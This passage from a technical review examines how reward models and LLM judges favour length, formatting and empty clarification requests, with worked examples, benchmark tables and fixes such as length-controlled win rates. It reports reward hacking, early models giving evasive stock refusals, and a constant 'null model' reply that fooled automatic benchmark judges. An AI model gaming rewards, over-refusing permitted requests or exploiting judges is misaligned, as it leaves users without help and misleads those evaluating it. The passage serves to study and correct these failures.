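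The benefit was less clear outside these controlled pairs. On RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, removing the length direction lowered average accuracy from 70.1% to 69.3%. Removing it raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8% when the reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics problems, but nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa.

For chat prompts, the researchers built a new direction from the longest and shortest answers to AlpacaEval questions. After a correction for length, the repaired reward models' choices beat the originals' for four of the five models. The exception was the AllenAI model, with a win rate of 46.2%, even though it had penalised padding in mathematics the most. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that a repair aimed at one attribute may also shift training pressure to others.

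### When a length penalty makes an empty reply win

Developers can also create a preference for short answers themselves, by charging too much for length. Suppose they subtract λ points for every 100 tokens:

total = score − λ × tokens / 100

In this invented example, a user asks a clear question that needs a detailed explanation, and the reward subtracts λ for every 100 tokens in the reply. A good answer takes 300 tokens and scores 10 before the penalty. A generic request for clarification takes 12 tokens and scores 1, because it doesn't help with a clear question, though it could with an ambiguous one. After the penalty, the answer scores 10 − 3λ and the request scores 1 − 0.12λ. These are equal when 9 = 2.88λ, so the request scores higher once λ exceeds 3.125.

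| λ | Full answer | Clarification request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 3.125 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.52 |

The reward model still scores the full answer nine points higher at every value of λ, so testing the reward model alone would not reveal the problem.

Optimisation makes the switch from full answers to clarification requests abrupt as λ rises. Suppose the reference model gives the full answer 95% of the time and the clarification request 5%, and β is 0.25. The optimal policy then gives the full answer about 99% of the time at λ = 3 but less than 0.1% of the time at λ = 4. In real training runs, Li and colleagues found that subtracting a length penalty rapidly shortened responses and worsened task performance at every strength they tried.

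In general, the short reply wins once λ exceeds

100 × (difference in score) / (difference in tokens)

This threshold varies from prompt to prompt. If the question is hard and the model's 300-token attempt scores only 3, the threshold falls to about 0.7. If a good answer needs 900 tokens and scores 10, the threshold is about 1. A penalty that looks safe on easy questions can therefore favour empty replies on the questions where users most need a full answer. The threshold also depends on the scale of the reward model's scores, so a λ that works with one reward model may be far too high for another.

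The outcome changes if the policy can write a good concise answer. At λ = 4, a 60-token answer that scores 9 has a total of 6.6, well above both the 300-token answer and the clarification request. The request would have a higher total only if λ exceeded about 16.7.

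## Short replies that ask for clarification instead of answering

A heavy length penalty can make a request for clarification score higher than a full answer. This is a failure only if the user's question was already clear, because asking for clarification may be the best reply to an ambiguous one. To identify the failure, we have to consider how much the clarifying question helps the user as well as how short the reply is.

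### Targeted and generic questions

A targeted clarifying question asks for a missing fact that would change the answer, while a generic one could follow any prompt. For example, "How long should I boil an egg?" doesn't specify the yolk, and a soft one takes about six minutes while a hard one takes about ten. If the user adds "for a soft yolk", nothing important is missing.

| Reply | Yolk not specified | Soft yolk specified |
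|---|---|---|
| "Do you want the yolk soft or hard?" | Settles whether the answer is six minutes or ten | Asks for something the user has already said |
| "Could you clarify what you mean?" | Leaves the user to work out what is missing | Gives the user nothing |

A clarifying question can be useful after one prompt and useless after another, so judging it requires reading the prompt. Reward models that barely use the prompt, like those Cai and colleagues tested, would be poor at telling useful clarifying questions from useless ones.

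*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) gives an example in which a simulated user requests the operating loss carryforward from a financial table that lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. One model replied, "Could you provide more context?" The user only repeated the request, and the model then gave a figure that wrongly combined the two years. A model trained to clarify replied with a question about which period the user meant and, after the user specified 2019, gave the right number.

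They also measured how a model scores when it follows a fixed template to ask for clarification before every answer. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's scores on three sets of questions, where 1 is a perfect score. The AmbigNQ scores count only exact matches, while the other two give partial credit.

| | Ambiguous questions | Answers directly | Always asks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACIFIC (financial tables) | 16% | 0.312 | 0.177 |
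| AbgCoQA (text passages) | 22% | 0.320 | 0.228 |
| AmbigNQ (general knowledge) | 79% | 0.058 | 0.076 |

Always asking for clarification lowered the score on datasets where most questions were clear, even though the simulated user always replied. It may have helped slightly on AmbigNQ, but the difference was only nine questions out of 500. When the model could choose whether to ask, it asked for clarification more often on PACIFIC's clear questions (41%) than on its ambiguous ones (33%).

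### When a question is worth the extra turn

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 to the user and a wrong one 0. The model's best guess is right with probability p. Asking costs the user c in time and effort, but the reply then lets the model answer correctly. Answering at once is worth p on average and asking is worth 1 − c, so the model should ask when

1 − p > c

Asking is better than guessing when the chance of guessing wrong is greater than c, the penalty for an extra turn. If c is 0.2 and two readings are equally likely, the model should ask, because asking is worth 0.8 and guessing 0.5. If one reading is 90% likely, it should answer, because guessing is worth 0.9.

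This assumes that the question always resolves the ambiguity. If it does so only with probability s, and the model otherwise has to guess anyway, asking is worth s + (1 − s)p − c. The model should then ask when

s × (1 − p) > c

If a request has two equally likely readings and the penalty for asking a question (c) is 0.2, a question is worthwhile only if it resolves the ambiguity more than 40% of the time. A generic question that does so 10% of the time gains 0.05, which is less than the penalty. On a clear request, the probability that the model's best guess is right (p) is close to 1, so no question gains enough to outweigh the penalty.

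If a wrong answer does harm worth h, rather than just being useless, the model should ask a question that always works when (1 + h)(1 − p) > c. With h at 2 and c at 0.2, it should ask even when it is 90% sure, because the left side is 0.3. An agent that deletes the wrong files could do that much harm, while a wrong guess about an egg does little.

A model can also answer both readings: "Six minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a hard one." For the egg question, this is better than asking, since the user reads only a few extra words. But each additional reading lengthens the reply, so a reward that penalises length can also discourage this option. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* describes a model trained with adjustable penalties for asking and for covering several readings.

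*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) found that raising one penalty made the model ask for clarification less often, and raising another made it less likely to give several answers at once.

Developers' written guidance may not specify how unsure a model should be before it asks for clarification. OpenAI's first Model Spec, a 2024 document on how its models should behave, included "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among its default behaviours, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. The same list included an instruction to be "thorough but efficient", which doesn't set a threshold either.

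A developer can set a limit on the average number of questions a model asks, instead of choosing the penalty for each question. Rajput and Vogelstein did this with a 7-billion-parameter coding model in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026). After each batch of tasks, the penalty per question rose if the model had asked more questions than the limit allowed and fell if it had asked fewer. They counted each question separately, so the model could not avoid the penalty by putting several in one message.

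Before training, the model asked 0.86 questions per task and passed 69% of the tests on its code. With a budget of 0.75, it asked fewer questions and its pass rate rose by about 6 percentage points in one run and 7 in another. A budget of 0.5 roughly halved the number of questions without significantly changing the pass rate. With budgets of 0 and 0.25, however, the model did worse than before training.

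Better questions explain only part of the gain. Runs with budgets too loose to restrict the model still outperformed the untrained model, which suggests that the model also learned to write better code. Every task description in the experiment had a deliberate defect, so the results don't show whether the model would have bothered users who gave clear instructions.

### Why single-turn labels favour a guess

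In ordinary preference data, annotators choose between two replies before the conversation continues, so a guess looks complete beside a clarifying question that contains no answer. Suppose half the annotators who read the ambiguous egg question have a soft yolk in mind. To them, "six minutes" is a correct answer, and they never see the user who wanted a hard yolk. Annotators penalize the clarifying question for the extra turn without crediting it for the better answer that would follow.

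Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, suggest that this is why chat models rarely ask for clarification. They add that annotators may see even a wrong or long-winded attempt as more helpful than a question. They used a language model to classify 600 queries from OpenAssistant and found that more than 23% lacked information essential to a good answer. One user, for example, wanted places to park near 72nd Street. GPT-4 usually answered directly, no matter how much information was missing.

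This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because Herlihy and colleagues did not train models on different kinds of labels. GPT-4's behavior could have come from elsewhere, such as the example answers it learned to imitate before preference training.

### Judging the answer that follows

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, proposed labelling a question by the answer it leads to. An annotator replies to the question, reads the model's next answer and judges whether it is the one they wanted. They tested the idea with simulated users instead of people:

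1. For each prompt, a model writes six clarifying questions, and another model writes a direct answer.
2. The simulation creates one user for each answer that human annotators had accepted as correct. Each user replies to each question with their own answer in mind.
3. A model reads each reply and gives a final answer.
4. Each question or direct answer scores the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

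Suppose four users ask how long to boil an egg, and two want a soft yolk while two want a hard one. The direct answer "six minutes" satisfies half of them, while asking "soft or hard?" leads to the right answer for all four, so the question is rated higher. If "Could you clarify what you mean?" only makes the users repeat themselves, the model still has to guess and again satisfies half of them. Ties go to the direct answer, which discourages generic questions without the need to define them. When the prompt already specifies a soft yolk, the direct answer satisfies everyone, so no question can be rated higher.

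But the rule gives very little weight to the user's time. A clarifying question wins if it helps even one more user in the group, however small the improvement. With the penalty of 0.2 used above, the question would have to raise the share of satisfied users by more than 20 percentage points to win.

Zhang and colleagues used these labels to train three models with DPO and tested them on 1,960 general-knowledge questions, of which 1,172 were ambiguous. The table shows F1, a 0-to-100 measure of how well a model's answers match the accepted ones.

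| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, after imitating example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, with questions ranked by a single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, with questions ranked by the final answer | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on final answers | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

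Ranking questions by the final answer they led to gave scores 4.4 to 5.6 points higher than ranking them with an ordinary reward model. Both methods ranked the same candidate questions, so the reward model was worse at picking useful ones. As an explanation, Zhang and colleagues speculate that the reward model prefers answers over questions, but this part of the experiment didn't compare the two.

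The models that could choose whether to ask a clarifying question asked one 56% to 61% of the time and scored lower than those that always asked. F1 doesn't penalise the extra turn, so it favours constant asking. Asking helped even on unambiguous questions, where it raised Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3. The simulated users may have made it too easy to answer correctly after asking, because they knew the answer they wanted. The researchers discarded replies that contained that answer, but a reply could still hint at it.

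The models also learned little about which questions were ambiguous. Llama 2's choices about when to ask for clarification matched human judgements of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking at random at the same overall rate. It was somewhat better at recognising when its direct answer would be right. That may be the more useful skill, because clarification doesn't help if the model still can't answer the question.

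### When training rewards the asking itself

Developers who want a model to ask more questions can reward it for gathering information or penalise it for answering too soon. *When and What to Ask* (2026) describes a training method that does both and is designed to reward targeted questions. But if a reward can't distinguish targeted questions from generic ones, a model can earn it by asking any question.

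Li, Wu and Meng used two separate rewards, one for when to ask and one for what the question brings back. The first is a bonus based on whether the dataset marks the query as ambiguous:

| | Query is ambiguous | Query is clear |
|---|---|---|
| Model asks | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Model answers directly | −0.3 | 0 |

If a model assigns probability q to a query being ambiguous, its expected bonus is 0.6q − 0.3 for asking for clarification and −0.3q for answering. Asking gives the higher bonus once q exceeds one third, so the bonus alone favours asking about some queries that are probably clear. The reward for a correct final answer may move this threshold.

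After training, the 7-billion-parameter model asked for clarification on about 87% of the ambiguous PACIFIC queries and 26% of the clear ones. If 16% of the test queries were ambiguous, as in the dataset overall, about three in five of its clarifying questions were about clear queries. Its overall score still rose from 0.581 after supervised training alone to 0.795.

The second reward measures how much the user's reply helps:

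log P(correct answer | with the reply) − log P(correct answer | without the reply)

Here P comes from a copy of the model that doesn't change during training. A reply that only repeats the request should get almost no reward, because it doesn't make the correct answer more likely.

When Li, Wu and Meng removed this second reward from the training of a 3-billion-parameter model but kept the bonus for asking, the model still learned to ask about as often, but its score on the queries where it asked fell to nearly zero. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the same change lowered that score only from 0.768 to 0.700. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the difference between the two sizes may be partly due to chance.

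*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards an agent's questions for the information they bring in, without reference to a correct answer. It trains agents that help users over many turns, for example by booking travel or writing code. The method computes how likely the agent's next action is given the user's reply, and again with that reply replaced by "No information found." The larger the difference, the more reward the question earns.

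The information reward measures how much the reply changed the agent's behaviour, not how much it helped. "Could you tell me more?" might draw a long reply that greatly changes the next action but leaves out the customer number the agent needs. To limit this, Kong and colleagues combine the information reward with a reward for completing the task. A gate gives the information reward the most weight when all attempts at a task turn out equally well, since the task reward is then the same for each, and less weight as the results diverge.

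To check for generic questions, researchers examined the 10% of turns with the highest information reward, with and without the gate. They counted a question as targeted if it asked for at least one predefined detail, such as an order number, and as generic if it was a broad opener.

| | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the top 10% of turns | 58.8% | 32.3% |
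| Generic questions among the top 10% of turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average reward for a targeted question | 0.359 | 0.241 |
| Average reward for a generic question | 0.203 | 0.272 |
| Correlation of reward with response length | 0.157 | 0.352 |
| Average number of turns | 10.4 | 13.5 |
| Average response length | 105 | 141 |

Without the gate, generic questions received more reward on average than targeted ones, and conversations became longer. This advantage was small when Kong and colleagues compared turns with responses of similar length. With the gate, targeted questions kept a clear advantage in the same comparison.

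The percentages describe only the highest-rewarded turns, so they don't measure how often the agent asked generic questions overall. The experiment shows that a reward for information can favour generic questions, which is the incentive a policy would need to learn to ask them. The information reward also isn't enough by itself. When the researchers removed the task reward, one of the two models they trained scored slightly lower on average than before training.

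### Evasive replies from early harmlessness training

Some chat models have learned to give one stock reply to many different prompts. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from Anthropic, reports that many early policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. These replies were refusals and standard advice, not requests for clarification.

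The researchers attribute this to training too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A reply like "I can't answer that" probably scores very well on a harmful request. To give that reply, a model only has to learn which requests are harmful, which is easier than learning to be helpful.

The data collection method made the problem worse. For the harmlessness comparisons, crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two replies so that the researchers could explore the model's weaknesses. The model therefore learned what to avoid, but the data contained few examples of a good reply to a harmful request, such as one that explains the danger and tries to change the user's mind.

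Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflicted strongly in Anthropic's preference models, its name for reward models. One trained only on harmlessness data did much worse than chance at predicting which reply people found more helpful, so it must have tended to score the less helpful reply higher. The researchers partly fixed the evasive behaviour by including more helpfulness prompts in the reinforcement learning stage.

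In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that their crowdworkers had rewarded evasiveness. To remedy this, they later replaced the human harmlessness labels with about 183,000 comparisons made by a language model following written principles, and kept human labels for helpfulness. They report that the resulting model was "virtually never evasive" and would explain its objections to harmful requests.

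However, after too much training, this model began using a different stock phrase, telling users who sent hostile prompts that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues reduced such habits partly by rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction.

Helpfulness and harmlessness still conflict in newer reward models, but harmlessness training doesn't always make the models worse at judging helpfulness. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that models trained for helpfulness did better on standard helpfulness tests, while those trained for harmlessness did better on tests designed to catch replies that only look helpful.

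### Whether a chat model has learned to ask empty questions

There seems to be no published account of a chat model that learned to reply with generic requests for clarification during preference training. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) lists three other forms of reward hacking that recurred under PPO: high-scoring words in incoherent text, excessive length, and text on the right topic that doesn't do what the user asked. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) gives examples of overly long and overly cautious replies.

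*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) provides the closest evidence on length penalties. It found that a model trained with one could still become overly cautious, which shows that the penalty failed to prevent such replies but not that it caused them. The 3-billion-parameter model that kept asking for clarification but then answered badly is closer to the behaviour discussed here, but it was explicitly rewarded for asking.

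The explanation for how a length penalty could produce empty questions therefore combines observed steps with inferred ones.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Models sometimes ask generic questions before any training to clarify | Observed, as in the carryforward example |
| A length penalty can make such a question outscore a good answer | Follows from the arithmetic, but apparently not measured with a real reward model |
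| Training can spread one stock reply across many prompts | Observed for refusals and standard advice |
| A length penalty leads a chat model to answer clear prompts with generic questions | Inferred from the other steps |

Researchers could test the last step by training the same model with several strengths of length penalty and counting how often it replies to clear prompts with generic questions throughout training. They would also need to include ambiguous prompts, because a model that stopped asking questions altogether would score well on clear prompts but fail users whose requests were unclear.

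## Measuring the behaviour across attributes

Counting generic questions in a trained model's replies would test the policy directly. Developers can also look for a rewarded attribute earlier, in the labels or in the reward model, without a full training run. But a reassuring result at one stage doesn't guarantee one at the next.

| Stage | What developers can measure | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
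| Labels | How often the longer, more technical or list-formatted answer wins | How much weight the reward model will give the attribute |
| Reward model | How the score changes with the attribute | Which kinds of answer training will make common |
| Trained policy | How common the attribute is in new replies, and whether the replies are correct | Whether the reward or the loss caused the change |

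Checking the labels in Eisenstein and colleagues' helpfulness data would not have predicted that lists would spread. Similarly, the Skywork Llama model's lower scores for padded mathematics would not have predicted that chat answers would double in length in Li and colleagues' training run. A later section gives a proof that tests on fixed answers are not enough.

Measurements of the policy come closest to what users will see, but a rise in reward may be due mostly to longer answers. Singhal and colleagues therefore computed the non-length reward gain.

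### Pooled and within-prompt correlation

A common check on a reward model is the correlation between an attribute and the score. Suppose a reward model scores two answers to each of two prompts:

| Prompt | Tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 3 |
| A | 200 | 2 |
| B | 500 | 7 |
| B | 600 | 6 |

On each prompt, the longer answer scores a point lower, so the within-prompt correlation between length and score is −1. Training compares answers to the same prompt, so a policy trained on these scores would learn to write shorter answers. The pooled correlation across all four answers is +0.88, which looks like a strong preference for length only because it also compares answers to different prompts.

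The pooled correlation is positive because prompt B has both longer answers and higher scores. But only score differences within a prompt have meaning, so subtracting 4 from both of prompt B's scores would lose no information. It would lower the pooled correlation to −0.24 and leave the within-prompt correlation at −1.

To combine data from many prompts, we can subtract each prompt's average length from the lengths of its answers, do the same with the scores, and correlate the differences. Computing a separate correlation for each prompt also works, but it requires more than two answers per prompt, since the correlation between two points is always +1 or −1.

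Even the within-prompt figure doesn't isolate length, which is why skew and miscalibration use pairs of rewritten answers.

### Length-controlled win rates

Developers often summarise a trained policy by its win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers its answer to a baseline model's. AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo as both the baseline and the judge. The benchmark's designers originally did not correct for answer length because people had shown similar biases on the same data. Developers of competing models then exploited those biases further than human judges would probably have allowed.

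Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed that a prompt could easily change a model's win rate. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against itself is 50% by definition. It rose to 64.3% when they told the model to answer in as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9% when they told it to be concise.

Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences, which we can write as

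P(model beats baseline) = σ( θ + φ × tanh(Δ / s) + ψ × γₓ )

where σ is the logistic function from the DPO loss. The three terms cover the model, the length and the instruction:

- θ is the model's general strength relative to the baseline.
- Δ is the model's answer length minus the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the weight on length. The tanh function makes extra length count for less and less. A lead of one standard deviation contributes 0.76φ, and a second one adds only 0.20φ.
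- γₓ is the difficulty of instruction x for the baseline, and ψ is how much that difficulty affects the comparison.

The length-controlled win rate is the average of σ(θ + ψ × γₓ) over all instructions, which leaves out the length term. In an invented example, θ is −0.4, φ is 1, the instruction term is zero, and the model's answers are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The model wins 59% of the time, but its length-controlled win rate is 40%.

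Dubois and colleagues estimate the instruction difficulties once, using all the models, and then fit the other parameters separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the older scores. The table shows how much three models' win rates changed when the prompt went from concise to verbose.

| | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
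| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 23.0% to 23.2% |

The correction almost removed the effect of the prompt for Mixtral but left much of it for Claude 2.1. It also changed the ranking. An older version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. A Mistral model that combined DPO with best-of-16 sampling, and whose answers were 28% longer than the baseline's, fell eight places.

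Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes from 0.94 to 0.98. This is modest support for the correction, because the difference just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07) and Arena's voters also prefer longer replies.

Developers can still influence the corrected score. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) varied one Llama 3 8B model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29% by changing only the length requested in the prompt. The paper also argues that many prompts have no well-defined expected length. The correction doesn't address this, since it compares each answer's length with the baseline's rather than with what the prompt needs.

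### Style controls in public rankings

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes, with one strength for each chat model. In August 2024, the research group then running the site added four style features to the fit: length and the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. For each feature, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) uses

(A's amount − B's amount) / (A's amount + B's amount)

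and then normalises the result. Dividing by the sum makes a gap of 20 tokens count for more between short answers. Answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33 on this measure, and answers of 520 and 500 tokens by only 0.02.

Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. But when LMSYS left length out of the fit, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so if a study measures lists alone, its estimate for lists will include some of the effect of length.

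With all four controls, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. These shifts don't prove that voters were wrong. As LMSYS points out, step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better, so controlling for length may remove credit that the answer deserved.

Arena still uses style control but applies it differently across rankings. It publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, and released the code for both kinds when it was called LMArena. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search ranking went back to an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit by default in August 2025 because style affected search votes differently. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended the approach to emotional tone.

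Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which describes a competing ranking, reports a similar preference for length. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their rivals won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. The remaining votes were losses or ties. Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they took the wait as a sign of careful thought, so Scale AI also controls for loading time.

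The choice of controls can matter as much as the decision to use them. OpenAI's o3 often returned text without Markdown formatting, and controlling for formatting alone raised it from ninth place to fifth. Controlling for length and loading time as well returned it to ninth.

Tests of reward models can instead control for other attributes through the way the answers are written. For *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write answers with opposing views on social questions. They then produced each answer in 16 styles, covering every combination of verbose or concise, hard or easy to read, confident or unconfident, and warm or cold. Because verbose answers are confident exactly as often as concise ones, a preference for verbosity can't simply be a preference for confidence.

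Ghate and colleagues tested two Skywork reward models and four chat models acting as judges. Without information about the user, these models leaned towards verbose and confident answers. When a user's values favoured one answer and their style preferences favoured the other, the models tended to follow style. Given the user's full profile, the best model chose correctly about 75% of the time, compared with more than 99% when given only the relevant preferences. The 99% figure is high partly because the researchers kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 got right under those conditions.

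### The constant reply that topped the benchmarks

A model can win on a benchmark that controls for length or style without answering the instructions. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) entered a "null model" that gave the same uninformative reply to every instruction. The text of that reply caused the judge to misidentify the answers it was comparing.

| | Null model | Best verified model at the time |
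|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 76.9% | 51.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of ten | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Length control made the AlpacaEval result worse, because the constant reply was short and the correction compensated for that.

Judges don't favour every kind of empty reply. Zheng and colleagues also tried constant replies that contained only self-praise, and these won less than 1% of the time on AlpacaEval. A plain request for clarification would probably do badly too. The danger is greater when a judging model supplies the training reward, because the policy might then happen to produce text that the judge scores wrongly. Comparing replies across prompts is a simple safeguard, since no single text can answer all 805 AlpacaEval instructions.

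Zheng and colleagues called for defences against such cheating, but it is unclear what the three benchmarks have changed in response. Changes to rankings based on human votes are better documented, though these rankings have a different weakness. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some companies privately tested many versions of a model on Arena and published only selected scores. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

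Choosing the highest-scoring of several model versions is best-of-N applied to whole models. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of 5 points, the highest score would be about 10 points too high on average. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of a model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until it collects enough new votes. That month it also began discarding votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

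### Why length control misses empty replies

Suppose a model answers 70% of clear prompts at the same length as the baseline and wins half of those comparisons. On the other 30%, it asks for clarification in 12 tokens and almost always loses. Its raw win rate is about 35%.

The short replies lose, and the regression attributes those losses to length. Without the instruction term or any limit on φ, it predicts a win rate of 50% at equal length, the same as for a model that answered every prompt. The correction hides the failure because it assumes that a longer reply would have done better, when a longer request for clarification would still not answer a clear question.

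Dubois and colleagues anticipated a deliberate version of this problem. They cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left unchanged only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. They therefore added a penalty on large values of φ, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model before it attributes them to length. The penalty reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

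A simpler correction did much worse. It averages two win rates, one for prompts where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and one for prompts where it is shorter. Cutting the answers short raised this average by 40.8 points.

Arena's style control adjusts for brevity in a similar way. Before normalisation, its length measure for a 12-token reply compared with a 300-token answer is −0.92, close to the limit of −1. The value would be the same whether the 12-token reply was correct or empty.

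### A panel to track during training

Developers need to track several measures together because a single average can hide opposite failures. They can start by having people mark each prompt in a fixed set as clear or ambiguous and write a short, sufficient answer to each clear one. At every checkpoint, they sample several replies to each prompt and compare them with the reference model's replies.

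| Measure | How to calculate it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Length relative to need | Tokens in the reply divided by tokens in the sufficient answer | Many replies far above or below 1 |
| Reading grade | Flesch-Kincaid grade of replies that attempt an answer | Grade rises but accuracy doesn't |
| Lists | Share of replies with a list, by type of prompt | Lists in answers to simple questions |
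| Specific facts | Share of the necessary numbers, names and dates that the reply gives correctly | Share falls while length holds steady |
| Expressed confidence | Share of replies with a hedge, separately for right and wrong answers | Hedges disappear from wrong answers |
| Question-only replies | Share of replies that only ask a question, separately for clear and ambiguous prompts | Share rises on clear prompts or falls to zero on ambiguous ones |
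| Correct answers | Correct replies divided by all clear prompts | Share falls |

In an invented example, a model faces 100 clear prompts that each need an answer of about 150 tokens. Before training, it answers every prompt in 150 tokens and gets 90 right. After training, it gives 40 answers of 150 tokens, 30 padded answers of 288 tokens and 30 clarification requests of 12 tokens. It still gets 90% of the prompts it answers right.

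| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 150 | 150 |
| Median length in tokens | 150 | 150 |
| Replies under half or over one and a half times the needed length | 0% | 60% |
| Question-only replies | 0% | 30% |
| Correct, out of attempted answers | 90% | 90% |
| Correct, out of all clear prompts | 90% | 63% |

The mean and median length look normal because the padded replies and the empty ones cancel out. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking describes a similar problem, in which very different answers can get the same score because the reward compresses many qualities into one number.

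Changes in reading grade can cancel out in the same way. "Could you clarify what you mean?" has a Flesch-Kincaid grade of about 2.5. If 30% of replies become that question and the rest rise from grade 9 to grade 12, the average only moves from 9 to 9.1, so the panel calculates reading grade only for replies that attempt an answer.

A correctness score, by contrast, has to count every clear prompt. Otherwise a model can keep its accuracy high by asking for clarification whenever a question is hard. Arena fixed a similar flaw in its ranking of AI agents. Its steerability score measured only how often a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit. In September 2026, Arena began scoring every turn it could judge.

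### Judging models and human checks

Developers usually have a model do much of the work of judging whether each of thousands of replies is correct, is complete or only asks a question. Apart from length, the best-known biases of such judges concern the order of the answers and who wrote them. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo favoured the first of two answers. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes most of that effect.

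A judge may also favour its own answers. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large judge the same five models, each against GPT-4 Turbo's answers. Mistral Large won 45.5% of the time when it judged itself, compared with 32.7% when GPT-4 Turbo judged and 28.2% when Claude did. But Mistral Large also scored the other models generously, and all three judges ranked the five models in the same order. Self-preference may therefore matter more when two models are close than when one is clearly better.

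People are biased too, as the votes for long and slow-loading answers show. In 2026, Arena found that when it inserted comparisons into ongoing chats, voters favoured the answer on the left and also favoured models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. Arena now includes both effects in its fit.

Human checks are still useful because users know what they meant to ask and can recognise an empty reply at once. But they have to answer a specific question, such as "Does this reply give you what you asked for?", because asking only which reply is better lets length and formatting influence their choice again.

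The number of replies people read also matters. If 2% of replies are empty, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none. People will usually find problems faster by reading the shortest and longest replies to each kind of prompt, but they need a random sample to estimate how common those problems are.

People can also measure the judge's errors and correct for them. Suppose the judge flags 6% of replies to clear prompts as empty. Reviewers check a sample and find that it catches 80% of the empty replies and wrongly flags 3% of the others. The true share is then

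(flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate) = (0.06 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03) ≈ 3.9%

Reviewers should repeat this check throughout training, because the policy may shift towards kinds of empty reply that the judge is worse at detecting.

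## Corrections to the reward and to training

Once measurements show that a score favours the wrong attribute, developers can change the preference data, the reward model or the way training uses the score. Length-regularised DPO penalises every answer by the same amount per token, which may be too little for a padded reply about an egg and too much for a travel itinerary. Removing a length direction from a reward model's activations also applies one correction to every prompt, and an ensemble of reward models doesn't correct errors that all its members share. To avoid making answers too short, a correction needs some estimate of the right length for each prompt.

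### Data: pairs matched for length

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, changed the preference data. From a collection of 699,000 labelled pairs, they sampled 50,000 in which the preferred answer was clearly longer. GPT-4o-mini then rewrote the answers in two ways:

- **Same content, different length.** The rewrite keeps the meaning but matches the length of the other answer in the pair, for example by adding or cutting filler.
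- **Same length, different content.** The rewrite keeps the length but changes the substance, for example by removing details.

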